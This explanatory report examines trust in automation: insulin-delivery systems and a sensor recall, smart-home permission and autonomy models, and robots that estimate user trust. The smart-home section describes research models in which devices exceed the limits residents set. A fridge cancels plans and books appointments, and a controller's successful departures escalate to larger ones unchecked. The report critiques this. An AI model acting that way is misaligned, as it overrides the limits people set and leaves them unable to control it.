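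The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an early alert on 2 December and classified the recall in its most serious category on 4 February 2026. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January. These reports don't establish that the fault caused each injury, and other injuries may have gone unreported. The FDA warns that people who believe the readings may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin.

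The FDA does not say how many of those harmed were using automated delivery. But the Libre 3 Plus works with four of the five US systems that ADCES compares, and in such a system the fault could do harm in two ways at once, because the pump would cut back insulin while the user, seeing a low number, ate something sugary. A low-glucose alarm might well sound, wrongly prompting the user to eat sugar.

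A finger-prick test can expose the error because it measures glucose independently of the sensor, in blood rather than in the fluid around cells. Abbott and the FDA advise using a meter when readings don't match symptoms or expectations. But the user has to notice the mismatch, and someone who has relied on a sensor for months may base their expectations on its readings. Vandhna Sharma, an endocrinologist quoted in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), recommends the stricter rule of confirming every low reading with a finger-prick. This would catch the fault whenever the false reading was low enough to prompt a test, even if the user suspected nothing.

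The two measurements can also differ when nothing is wrong. Sharma says the sensor may lag the meter by as much as 15 minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 15-minute lag alone puts the two readings 30 mg/dL apart. A difference while glucose is steady is much stronger evidence of a fault.

Users could check for the recalled sensors even more easily, by entering the serial number on Abbott's website to find out whether their sensor came from the suspect line. They could then judge the chance of a fault in the sensor they were wearing instead of relying on the average.

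An earlier FDA notice covered Libre 3 sensors that read falsely high, the error in the worked example. It recorded two injuries and no deaths, but only a small number of sensors had the fault, so the counts do not show which kind of error is more dangerous.

### Ten objectives before full automation

People with diabetes and their families built the first open-source systems years before any company sold one, as *Fully closed-loop systems* recounts. AAPS does not let a new user switch everything on. AAPS's *Completing the Objectives* sets out ten objectives, which the user must complete in order:

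- **Objectives 1 to 3** cover setting up and learning the app. The user connects a sensor and a pump (a virtual one will do), practises tasks such as disconnecting the pump for a shower, and passes a multiple-choice exam. A wrong answer locks that question for an hour, and the answers may be in a different order next time.
- **Objectives 4 and 5** use an "open loop", in which the app only suggests changes. The user must carry out at least 20 suggestions by hand over at least seven days, then study how the app arrives at them, set a maximum basal rate and switch to a real pump.
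- **Objective 6** lets the app reduce insulin by itself when glucose is falling. It may not raise insulin above the usual basal rate, except to make up for insulin it has just withheld. This lasts at least five days, and the user corrects high glucose by hand.
- **Objective 7** closes the loop. The app may now add insulin, up to a cap that the user raises slowly from zero. The minimum is one day.
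- **Objective 8** adds automatic adjustment for changes in the user's sensitivity to insulin, for at least seven days.
- **Objectives 9 and 10** unlock micro-boluses and then rules the user writes, such as a lower target half an hour before a regular breakfast. Each takes at least 28 days.

The first eight objectives take about six weeks, and the last two can take three months or longer. The app is allowed to withhold insulin before it is allowed to add any, which makes sense because wrongly withholding a dose usually does harm more slowly than wrongly adding one. Withholding insulin can still cause harm, as the Libre 3 recall shows.

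The waiting periods can improve calibration in two ways. In the open loop, users see what the app would have done and can compare it with their own judgement before relying on the app. They also correct their settings, which makes the system more trustworthy. The drivers in the cruise control study had no such practice, only a manual.

But users complete the objectives by showing knowledge, finishing tasks and waiting for set periods, and no objective requires a particular glucose result. In objective 6, users are supposed to check that the app is not suspending insulin too often, but they can move on after five days whatever they find. Users might also stop checking after an uneventful month, as participants did in the flight simulations when the automation was constantly reliable.

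Permission can also be withdrawn. A user can reset an objective and go back to an earlier one. According to an older version of AAPS's *Release notes*, if a user ignores an update, the app returns to only reducing insulin 60 days after the release and to making suggestions after 90 days.

Companies and regulators moved in similar steps. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes an early roadmap that began with suspending insulin at low glucose, then moved to prediction and then to hybrid systems. Those steps governed which products reached the market, while AAPS applies similar steps to each new user.

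There is little evidence on whether staging works better than switching everything on at once. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children moved from injections to automated delivery in ten days. Exits from automatic mode fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month. But children who started without a protocol might also have improved with practice.

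### What commercial systems allow

As of July 2026, ADCES compares five systems sold in the United States. They differ in what users can set and in what happens when the sensor stops sending readings.

| System | Targets the user can choose (mg/dL) | For exercise | If sensor readings stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 | Target of 150, no automatic corrections | Fixed rate, then manual mode unless the user enters a blood reading in time |
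| Omnipod 5 | 100 to 150, in steps of 10 | Target of 150, basal doses roughly halved | Fixed rate until readings return |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | None; the usual range is 112.5 to 160 | Range of 140 to 160 | Manual mode until readings return |
| twiist | Any range between 87 and 180 | Any range between 87 and 250 | Manual mode until readings return |
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | User can pause insulin for a set time | Runs on blood readings the user enters, for up to 72 hours |

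The iLet gives the user the least control. It starts from the user's weight, calculates every dose and accepts no manual boluses. The user reports only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller, instead of counting carbohydrates. The iLet has no manual mode, so if the sensor is still missing after 72 hours, it stops delivering insulin and the user needs another source.

A setting that affects automated delivery in one system can have no effect on it in another. On the Omnipod 5, the glucose target affects automated delivery but the programmed basal rates don't. On Tandem's pumps, the basal rates and the correction factor (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose) affect it, and users can't choose a target. Someone who changes pumps could easily adjust a familiar setting and wrongly believe the automation will now behave differently.

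### Learning to trust the loop, or leaving it

Trust seems to grow as people watch the system work. Five adolescents interviewed for *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* struggled to trust the system at first. Seeing their glucose levels helped, though the flow of data could also be stressful. All five had well-controlled diabetes, so the study offers little evidence about people for whom the system worked badly. For *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system*, Rankin, Kimbell and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 adolescents and 21 parents after at least a year of use and heard of very few disruptions and little family conflict.

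A device can relieve users of a burden, however, without measurably raising their confidence. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* reports on a system that does not require users to announce meals. Everyone interviewed said it reduced the burden of diabetes, and some felt they were "on holiday" from it. Yet scores on a questionnaire about confidence in handling low glucose did not differ significantly between the closed-loop and usual-care periods. At most 16 people answered in either period, so the comparison could have missed a modest change.

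Many people gave up on the early systems. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system had stopped using the algorithm within three to six months. In one group of adults, 31 percent never switched the algorithm on. Among 71 children in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, time in automatic mode fell from 78 percent after four weeks to 63 percent after six months. People who stopped cited fear, but also cost, supply problems, technical frustrations and more work than they had expected, so much of this disuse had little to do with undertrust.

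Users of newer systems leave automatic mode less often. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who spent 94 percent of their time in automatic mode. They left it an average of 0.9 times a week and started slightly more than half of those exits themselves. They also did 3.4 finger-prick tests a day, though some were probably to calibrate the sensor rather than to check it. In *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, the median user spent 99 percent of the time in automatic mode, partly because the Omnipod 5 never reverts to manual mode by itself.

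Success is usually measured by time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a 13-week trial in which 165 children and adolescents used either the iLet or standard care. The iLet increased time in range by 10 percentage points, or nearly two and a half hours a day, which is roughly what someone like the participants gives up by refusing automation. Refusing for fear of low glucose is probably a mistake, because an analysis of 28 randomised trials, cited in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, found that all the systems it covered reduced time spent with low glucose.

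People with the poorest glucose control may lose the most from undertrust. Omnipod 5 users whose long-term glucose had been highest gained 27 percentage points of time in range, compared with 4 for those whose glucose had been lowest. Some of that difference would have appeared anyway, since unusually bad results tend to improve. Early studies suggest that people with higher long-term glucose use the algorithm less, possibly because keeping it running feels like more work to them.

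### Meals that nobody ate

Some users get more insulin from the system by entering carbohydrates they have not eaten. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a 46-year-old woman who used AndroidAPS said that when changing her settings had not been enough, she added "a few more fake carbs." The app then reacted more aggressively because it included them in its calculations.

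The user in the earlier example has a target of 110, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. This time their glucose really is 200, and the system is about to give 1.8 units. Impatient, they enter 10 grams of carbohydrate they haven't eaten, and the system adds a unit. The total of 2.8 units would lower their glucose to 60, below the usual limit of 70. The false entry also weakens the system's protection, because the algorithm's forecast now includes a rise in glucose from the food.

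But suppose the user is temporarily resistant to insulin, as some women are before a period, and each unit lowers their glucose by only 30, so the right dose is 3 units. The system's 1.8 units would leave them at 146, while 2.8 would bring them to 116, close to the target. The same false entry can therefore be dangerous or nearly right, depending on whether the user has information the algorithm doesn't.

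ADCES warns MiniMed users against entering fake carbohydrates because this risks low and unstable glucose. It also tells iLet users not to announce meals just to bring down high glucose, since this disrupts the system's learning. In a system that learns from past doses, one false entry can therefore affect later doses. FindATrial's *Fake-carb entries with the MiniMed 780G in children and adolescents* describes a trial that may show what the habit does in practice. Forty young people in Athens who habitually enter fake carbohydrates will continue for two weeks and stop for two weeks, in random order. No results seem to be available yet.

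Some users may enter false information because the device gives them no direct way to get what they want. This fits the MiniMed, whose users cannot change the bolus it suggests. It fits AndroidAPS less well, because that system has settings for almost everything and the woman in the study had tried several of them first. Entering a false meal may be quicker than finding the right setting, and its effect wears off by itself.

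Honest overrides can also cause problems. The American Diabetes Association's *AID Systems in Clinical Practice Evidence and Case Studies Workshop* describes a teenager on a Tandem pump whose glucose kept going low because they frequently overrode the system and then took too much sugar to treat the lows. But *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop* found that people who gave themselves more boluses spent more time in range and no more time low. These were probably mostly meal doses, so the finding supports doing the user's part well rather than overriding the algorithm.

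### Who should set the target

CamAPS FX, an app used in Europe and Australia, gives users far more choice of glucose target than most US systems do. Users can set any target from 80 to 198 mg/dL, and a different one for each half-hour of the day. Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, analysed data from 8,604 users. Most users were cautious. Targets between 100 and 119, around the default of 105, accounted for 62 percent of the data, and targets below 90 for only 2 percent.

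Users with lower targets spent more time in range but also had more lows. At targets under 90, users averaged 81 percent of their time in range, and the median user spent 4.5 percent of the time below 70, which is above the recommended limit of 4 percent. At 100 to 119, the figures were 72 percent and 2.2 percent, and at 140 to 159 they were 64 percent and 1.4 percent. People chose their own targets, so these differences are not purely the effect of the setting. Someone prone to lows, for example, may choose a high target to avoid them.

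Results differed so much by age that no single target would suit both the oldest and the youngest users. Users aged 66 and over spent an average of at least 70 percent of the time in range at every target with enough data. Children under seven averaged 65 percent at targets around the default. At a target of 90 to 99, they averaged 71 percent but also spent 4.2 percent of the time low.

Severe lows were rare. Users reported 11 in more than 500,000 days, or about one for every 125 years of use. None happened at a target below 90, but this is weak evidence of safety because people used such targets so seldom that the expected number was less than one. Targets below 100 accounted for about an eighth of the days and four of the 11 severe lows. The risk may be higher at these targets, though 11 events are too few to be sure.

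The best argument for limits is that users make mistakes and the system cannot always undo them. Seven of the 11 severe lows appeared to follow manual doses that were too large. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* notes that closed-loop systems cannot make up for an excessive bolus given for overestimated carbohydrates. Makers also have to show that a system is safe across the settings it allows. They can test three targets thoroughly, but not every combination of 119 targets across 48 half-hours. The iLet's results show that a system can help users even when it gives them almost no control over its settings.

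These reasons justify limiting doses better than they justify limiting the choice of targets. A target partly reflects what the user wants to avoid. Someone who lives alone and has passed out from low glucose may reasonably accept more time with high glucose to have fewer lows, and an algorithm cannot infer that preference from glucose readings. If the system doesn't let the user express it, the user can still switch the automation off or enter false information, and both are probably worse than a target of 140.

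Even the open-source developers set fixed limits on what users can choose. AAPS, for example, does not allow the cap on active insulin to exceed 7 units for a child or 22 for an adult. For very young children, a parent usually chooses the settings and has to weigh the risk of lows for a child who may be too young to describe what a low feels like.

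## Smart homes: letting residents decide what devices may do

A smart home has devices, such as thermostats, locks, lights and speakers, that connect to the internet and can act on their own. Few of them can hurt someone as quickly as an insulin pump. But a home may have dozens of these devices, they exchange data with one another, and their makers can update them long after the sale. Residents have to decide what each device may do and who may receive its data, and an update can undo those decisions.

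### Why control might matter for trust

Kounelis, Baldini and colleagues (2014), in *Building Trust in the Human-Internet of Things Relationship*, argue that trust in networked devices depends on agency, meaning a person's ability to intervene in a system and tailor it. Someone who hands a task to a device gives up some power to act. If they can choose what to hand over and take it back, delegating remains their decision, and they can revise its terms as they learn how the device behaves. Residents therefore need to make choices during use, even case by case, as well as having the protections that engineers build in beforehand. These choices cover who gets access, which actions to authorise and what recipients must do with the data afterwards.

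The researchers built a prototype called SecKit to show how this could work. A resident lists the devices and services they deal with and rates each one separately on different qualities. In one example, an indoor weather station is very trustworthy at measuring temperature but untrustworthy on privacy, because it sends data to a cloud service without letting the user choose which data. Each rating consists of three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A privacy rating of 0.2 for belief, 0.5 for disbelief and 0.3 for uncertainty would make the station "very untrustworthy", since disbelief is larger than either of the other numbers. Including uncertainty lets the resident distinguish a device with a bad record from one they know nothing about.

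SecKit then uses these ratings in rules, each with an event, a condition and an action. Under one rule, if a service requests the resident's data (the event) and is rated untrustworthy on privacy (the condition), SecKit refuses the request (the action). Rules can also delay or alter a request, or ask the resident for consent. Another rule lowers a device's rating when someone reports a privacy violation.

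To help residents choose rules, SecKit includes models of how harm could happen. In one, outsiders read a home's sensors to learn when it is empty, and thieves break in. The suggested remedy is a rule restricting outside access to the sensors. Residents can share ratings, rules and risk models, so they don't all have to work these out alone.

The argument is a good reason to give residents control, but a weaker reason to think that control makes their trust more accurate. People may feel safer with a settings page whether or not the settings do much. In the online privacy experiments reported in *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013), people who felt more in control of releasing their information were willing to disclose more sensitive information. Control helps residents judge how much to trust a device only if they can tell what a setting does. Kounelis and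 colleagues left for future work the question of whether people with different levels of expertise could use SecKit.

### Autonomy that a device earns or loses

Residents could also grant autonomy by degrees. Alessandro Sapienza and Rino Falcone propose five levels in *On the Users’ Acceptance of IoT Systems* (2018), where IoT stands for the Internet of Things, the network of connected everyday objects. They illustrate the levels with a fridge:

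- At level 0, it keeps food cold and does nothing else.
- At level 1, it also reports information, such as its temperature.
- At level 2, it acts alone, for example by choosing a temperature that suits everything inside it.
- At level 3, it works with other devices, for example by getting the heating system to cool a hot house.
- At level 4, it goes beyond what the user asked. It might detect that the user has a fever, cancel their dinner with friends and book a medical examination.

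The user has a trust score between 0 and 1 for each level. The user blocks a task if the score for its level is below 0.3 and accepts it if the score is above 0.6. In between, the user asks the device to explain what it is doing and then decides. Accepting a task adds 0.05 to the score for its level and 0.025 to the score for the next level up. Blocking a task subtracts 0.1 from the score for its level, 0.05 from the next and 0.025 from the one after that. The penalties are larger than the rewards because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

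The model's "cautious" user starts with scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 for the five levels. This user lets the fridge report its temperature but asks for an explanation if it tries to change the temperature by itself. After the user has accepted five reports, the score for level 2 is 0.5 + (5 × 0.025) = 0.625, and the fridge can adjust its temperature without an explanation. Suppose the user then comes home to frozen lettuce and blocks the next adjustment. The level 2 score drops to 0.525, so the user will ask for an explanation next time, and it takes two accepted adjustments to reverse the drop. The score for level 3 also falls, from 0.25 to 0.2, so the fridge is further from being allowed to cooperate with the heating.

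The model also has a separate score for how well the device performs at each level. This starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a success and falls by 0.1 after a failure, so a device that succeeds more than two times in three will gain trust on average. If the fridge gets one task in five wrong, it typically gains 0.2 over ten tasks, from eight successes and two failures. Its score tends to climb towards the maximum, although a 20 percent failure rate would be intolerable for booking medical appointments. The rule doesn't account for how serious a failure is, and the decision about whether to check a device depends on that.

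The same device could also lose its permission through bad luck. Two failures at the start lower the performance score from 0.5 to 0.3, where the simulated user rejects every explanation. The device then gets no further chance to show that it works at that level. The formula therefore produces the self-perpetuating disuse that Lee and See described.

Sapienza and Falcone tested the model only in computer simulations, each with one user and ten devices over 1,000 rounds. When the devices never failed, trust reached its maximum at every level, which the researchers acknowledge follows from a rule with no built-in limit on trust. When devices failed half the time at level 3, the cautious user almost immediately stopped them from trying level 4. But the same failure rate at level 0 did not affect trust in the higher levels. A real resident whose fridge couldn't keep food cold would probably not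 let it manage the heating, and with good reason, since a faulty thermometer could spoil both tasks. In a later version, *A Theoretical Model for the Human-IoT Systems Interaction*, they explain that they lacked real data and so distinguished their types of user only by how willing the users were at the start.

One of the model's aims is to push users to accept more of the technology. *Rethinking Trust in the Internet of Things* criticises this view of trust as merely a precondition for adoption, because it can obscure how malleable people's privacy decisions are and how much more power suppliers have than consumers. It argues that policy should focus instead on making the technology trustworthy. A resident who wants the fridge to stay at level 1 forever hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and a device that keeps testing that limit would be a nuisance.

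### When a device departs from its instructions

A device might do a job better by using more resources, or different ones, than the resident allowed. *The role of decisional autonomy in User-IoT systems interaction* (Falcone and Sapienza, 2022) therefore distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Autonomy of execution covers what a device can do and which resources it may use. Autonomy of decision is how far the device may depart from the level of execution the resident assigned.

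Their levels differ from the fridge's, because a higher level here means that the device needs less help. At level 3 it uses only its default resources. At level 2 it also needs an outside resource, and at level 1 it needs another agent instead. If a device expects to succeed less than half the time at its assigned level, it considers switching. For each alternative, it multiplies the expected improvement by an estimate of how likely the user is to accept the change:

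acceptance = (4w ÷ k + D) × m

Here w is the user's initial willingness to let devices decide, k is the number of levels moved, and D is the device's current decision-making autonomy. The factor m is 1 for a move up and 0.9 for a move down, which uses more resources. The formula can give more than 1 for willing users, so it is better to treat the result as a score than as a probability.

Suppose a resident tells a heating controller to warm a bedroom at level 3, where its estimated chance of success is 40 percent. Consulting an online weather service (level 2) would raise this to 70 percent, and closing the window blinds (level 1) would raise it to 80 percent. The resident is wary, so w and D are both 0.1. The weather service has an acceptance score of 0.45, and multiplying this by the improvement of 0.3 gives 0.135. The blinds have an acceptance score of 0.27, and multiplying this by 0.4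 gives 0.108. The controller picks the weather service, which has the higher result and is the smaller departure from level 3.

If it works, D rises to 0.19, because the new value is nine-tenths of the old one plus a tenth of the result, with success counted as 1. After four successes D is about 0.41. If the expected success rates haven't changed, the controller will now prefer the blinds. Several small, successful departures have led to a larger one without the resident changing any setting.

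In the simulations, letting devices switch levels when they expected to do badly improved performance by 9.4 percent on average, and letting them switch more freely improved it by 13.5 percent. But users' assessments of the devices at level 4, the most self-sufficient level, fell by 4.1 percent in the first case and 9.5 percent in the second, because devices avoided the levels where they were weak and so had fewer chances to improve their ratings there. Falcone and Sapienza reasonably put actual performance ahead of how trustworthy a device seems.

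But these gains also appeared for simulated users who began with no willingness to let devices decide. That is good if the user wanted a warm bedroom and didn't mind how, but bad if they had set the limit for another reason, such as keeping the family's schedule away from an online service. Because a performance score doesn't distinguish between these cases, residents would need a way to mark some limits as fixed, however well the device performs by crossing them.

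### Rules, temporary permissions and predicted choices

The controls people can buy are simpler. Many smart-home systems offer trigger-action rules, such as "if there is motion after sunset, turn on the hall light". People can misunderstand when these rules run, even though they look easy to write. For example, a rule might close the windows when it starts to rain. If someone opens a window during a storm, the rule does nothing, because the rain has already started. A resident who thought the rule would keep the windows closed while it rains would not expect the rain to get in.

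Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten kinds of error in trigger-action rules. They showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of which had errors, and asked what would happen. For most kinds of error, people were worse at predicting what the faulty rules would do than what the correct ones would do. Rereading a rule is therefore a poor way to check it. Trying it out is better, though a resident may have to wait for the trigger, such as rain, to occur.

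Rules can also work as written and still be unsafe. A rule that opens the windows when a room gets too warm lets anyone who can turn on the heater open the windows. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) examined 19,323 rules from IFTTT, a service that links apps and devices. They judged about half to be potentially unsafe because the rules could leak private information or let an outsider trigger an action. Several of the same researchers later studied 732 rules that 28 people had installed and found far fewer realistic risks. The later result is a better guide to everyday danger because the harm depends on who can set off the trigger in a particular home, although the sample was small.

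Temporary permissions limit the damage from a bad choice. Android and iOS let users give an app access to their location just once, and Android can withdraw permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for months. Some smart locks accept a guest's code only on certain dates. With an expiry date, nobody has to remember to revoke access. Expiry works less well for a smoke alarm's permission to turn off the heating, which should remain even if it hasn't been used for months.

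If permissions expire often, users also have to answer questions often. A system could ask less by predicting their answers. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) studied 131 people's decisions about what their phone apps could access. Phones usually ask the first time an app requests a type of access and then reuse the answer, even if the circumstances of a later request are quite different. The researchers instead trained a program on people's past decisions and behaviour, and on the context of each request. It would allow or refuse requests by itself and ask the user only when its prediction was uncertain. It predicted people's decisions correctly 96.8 percent of the time, making about a quarter as many errors as the usual method.

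That still leaves about one error in 31. Whether this is acceptable depends on the request, since wrongly letting an app read the time zone does no harm, while wrongly unlocking a door could do a great deal. Choices in a home are also harder to predict than choices on a phone, which usually has one user. If one resident always lets the camera run and another always turns it off, their combined history is little help in predicting what either would want.

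Many people never use the controls. Amazon's Echo speakers had an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* explains that this option processed commands on the speaker instead of in Amazon's cloud. Amazon stated that fewer than 0.03 percent of Echo users had chosen it, according to the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7. Only some Echo models offered the option, but even if one user in ten could have chosen it, fewer than 0.3 percent of those people did. The figure doesn't separate people who were happy with the default from people who had never heard of the alternative.

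### How a settled choice can lapse

Even a careful choice about what a device may do can become outdated. In an essay published by HIIG, a Berlin institute, Jonathan Fox of the technology company Cisco writes that people start using a technology with certain beliefs about how it works. The technology then changes, often gradually, and they carry on as before, without a chance to "renegotiate the conditions of trust". Fox was writing about personal data, but the same can happen when a device's behaviour changes.

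In the winter of 2015–16, a faulty software update drained the batteries of Nest thermostats. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes how the writer Nick Bilton set his thermostat to 70°F overnight and woke at 4 a.m. to a crying baby and a room at 64°F. The update came out in December, but the fault took about two weeks to appear, so a check on the day of the update would have found nothing wrong. The thermostat's good record was also weaker evidence about the new version than it seemed, because it came largely from the old software.

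Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5 percent of its customers. The repair could take nine steps, including removing the thermostat from the wall and charging it by cable, first for 15 minutes and later for at least an hour. Bilton wrote that an "untold number" of customers were affected, while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, calls Bilton one of a select few. For an owner who was away during a freeze, a burst pipe would have been serious however many others were affected. A cheap independent thermometer that sends a warning when a house gets too cold would catch this fault and many others, whatever the cause.

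The thermostats' links to other devices can fail too. Higginbotham reports that a separate server fault had been frustrating the companies whose products worked with Nest, and that Nest had known about it for more than a month.

The oldest Nest thermostats lost these links altogether in 2025. Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* states that from 25 October 2025 the affected models, released between 2011 and 2014, would no longer work with its apps. Owners could still set the temperature on the thermostat itself, but could no longer control it remotely or receive notifications. The thermostats would get no more security updates but would keep sending Google logs for diagnosing faults.

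The most serious loss was the link that let Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, shut off the heating in an emergency. The thermostat might still display "Connected" after Google had disconnected it from the apps, and the heating would keep coming on every morning as usual, so a resident could easily conclude that nothing had changed. Google emailed the owners and offered most of those in the United States and Canada a discount on a new model. But the email could have gone to a landlord or a previous resident, and the person at risk may have seen only the screen.

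Data settings can change in the same way. On 28 March 2025, Amazon withdrew the Echo option that kept voice recordings in the house, because new AI features depended on processing in its cloud. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that owners who did nothing were moved automatically to a setting called "Don't save recordings". Despite its similar name, this setting lets recordings leave the house. Amazon told the people affected, who were few. But they were probably the customers who cared most about keeping their recordings at home, and they could now do that only if they stopped using the speaker's voice assistant.

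It would be better for a device to ask for permission again only when an update widens what the device may do, sends data somewhere new or removes a safety function, and to keep the old limit in place until someone answers. Most updates fix faults, and residents who were asked about every one would soon approve them all without reading.

### Homes with several residents

Sapienza and Falcone's simulations have one user, but most conditions in a shared home affect people who didn't set them. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied 18 people in homes with several residents and found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Most participants were installers, so the study may well understate how much the other residents minded.

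This affects the calibration of trust as well as fairness. The installer knows which rules exist and sees the warnings in the app, while other residents see only a light that goes off for no apparent reason. They have less information for judging the device, and if they distrust it, they may be able to limit it only by unplugging it. The later IFTTT study also found that many rules monitored family, friends and neighbours, possibly without their knowledge.

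Separate accounts would help, but they need finer settings than full access or none. He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things*, surveyed 425 people about who should be able to use which functions of a device. Their answers varied between functions of the same device, and with their relationship to the user and the circumstances. A parent might let a child play music on a speaker but not order goods through it, and let a babysitter use the lights only while in the house.

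Some disagreements between residents have no technical solution, such as when two people want different temperatures in the same room. But every resident should probably be able to see which devices are recording, work the lights and heating by hand, and leave when the doors are locked. Access should also end when someone moves out, since a former partner who can still open the lock or watch the camera is a danger the remaining resident may not know about.

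### Who should do the work

The main objection to user control is that residents are given a job they didn't ask for and then blamed for doing it badly. A home with 20 devices, each with ten settings, has 200 settings to manage. Lisinska and Weerawardhana (2022), in *Trusted Internet of Things at home and in the workplace*, point out that people may not know that they need to check their privacy options, or how. They cite a survey in which 19 percent of UK adults, about 10 million people, lacked fundamental digital skills such as connecting to a Wi-Fi network or updating a password. They also note that people who say they are worried about privacy take few steps to protect it.

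A maker can blame owners for a device's settings by saying they had a choice, even if the option was buried in a menu. Nest owners could choose the temperature but had little say over what happened if the thermostat failed to deliver it. The company's service agreement at the time of the 2016 failure ran to 8,000 words and barred customers from suing, leaving them with confidential arbitration.

The objection is a strong argument against relying on user control alone, but it doesn't justify taking control away. Safe defaults protect residents who never open the settings, and residents with different needs can still change them. For example, a thermostat could keep a minimum temperature without an internet connection and still let its owner set everything else. Residents who can rely on the defaults also have fewer settings to worry about, so they can give the important ones more attention.

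Safe defaults have drawbacks too. A speaker that sends nothing to the cloud may recognize fewer requests, and a lock that blocks all remote commands is useless to someone at work who wants to let in a plumber. Makers have a commercial reason to exaggerate these drawbacks. A reasonable test is whether a resident who never changed the settings would be surprised to learn what the device does. If so, the maker should have to ask the resident first, and should bear most of the blame if it didn't.

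### What EU law requires

Two recent EU laws cover part of this. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data their use generates and lets them share it with another company. Sellers must tell buyers before the purchase what data the product will produce. The maker may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also make the data easy for users to access by default, and directly where relevant and feasible.

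The Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report serious security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products will then need a secure default configuration. Security updates will normally install automatically, but users must be able to opt out. Where technically feasible, makers must supply security updates separately from updates that change functions, so that residents can get a security fix without accepting new behaviour.

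Makers must also provide security support for as long as people are expected to use the product, which in most cases means at least five years. They must give buyers the end date at purchase and, where feasible, display a notice on the product when support ends. A five-year minimum alone would not have extended support for the early Nest thermostats, which Google supported for 11 to 14 years. But a notice on the thermostat would have reached residents who never saw Google's email.

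Personal data also falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires protective defaults and restricts new uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. If a company relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. These rules give residents some of the ability to renegotiate that Fox wanted, at least with companies. They protect residents much less from the person who installed the camera, because the regulation exempts purely household activities.

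These laws mostly guarantee information, security and access to data. None of them expressly entitles residents to set their own limits on what a device does, or to keep a setting that the maker wants to withdraw.

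## Robots that estimate their user's trust

Sapienza and Falcone gave their simulated smart-home users exact trust scores. Real users have no such scores, so some researchers are building machines that estimate a person's trust from what the person does or reports and adjust their own behaviour accordingly. A drone might warn an operator who keeps relying on it in a storm. A household robot might put off a risky job until its user has seen it do easier ones.

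### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predict trust from two running totals. Each success adds to a total a, each failure adds to a total b, and the predicted trust is a ÷ (a + b), a number between 0 and 1. This is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion, with parameters a and b. The starting totals represent the person's trust before using the machine. As in Sapienza and Falcone's model, failures usually have a larger weight than successes.

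One of Guo and Yang's examples is a home robot that reminds an elderly person of medical appointments. Suppose the owner starts with a = b = 2, which gives a trust of 0.5, and each correct reminder adds 1 to a. After eight correct reminders, trust is 10/12, or 0.83. The robot then sends the owner to an appointment that the doctor has moved. If a failure has a weight of 3, b rises from 2 to 5 and trust falls to 10/15, or 0.67. The robot needs 15 more correct reminders to bring trust back to 0.83 (25/30), nearly twice the eight it needed at first.

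The same failure lowers trust more if it comes early. If the first reminder were wrong, trust would fall from 0.5 to 0.29, but after 100 correct reminders, a wrong one would lower it only from 0.98 to 0.95. If a robot is consistently right 90 percent of the time, predicted trust with these weights eventually settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. The tally predicts how much the owner will trust the robot, which may differ from the robot's success rate.

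The model reacts slowly when reliability suddenly falls. Suppose the robot has given 100 correct reminders when its link to the clinic's calendar breaks, and every second reminder is then wrong. After five more reminders, three of them wrong, predicted trust is still 0.90. It falls to 0.5 only after 100 reminders at the new error rate, because the long good record outweighs the recent failures.

Discounting old evidence speeds this up. If the program multiplies both totals by 0.9 before adding each new result, then after 100 correct reminders a is about 10 and b is almost zero. The same five reminders now bring the estimate down to 0.50. But the estimate also overreacts to bad luck. A single failure after a perfect record cuts it from 1.0 to 0.75, and 20 successes later it is back at 0.96, so the failure soon has little effect. A machine that can detect which conditions it is working in,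 such as rain or dry weather, would avoid both problems by keeping separate totals for each.

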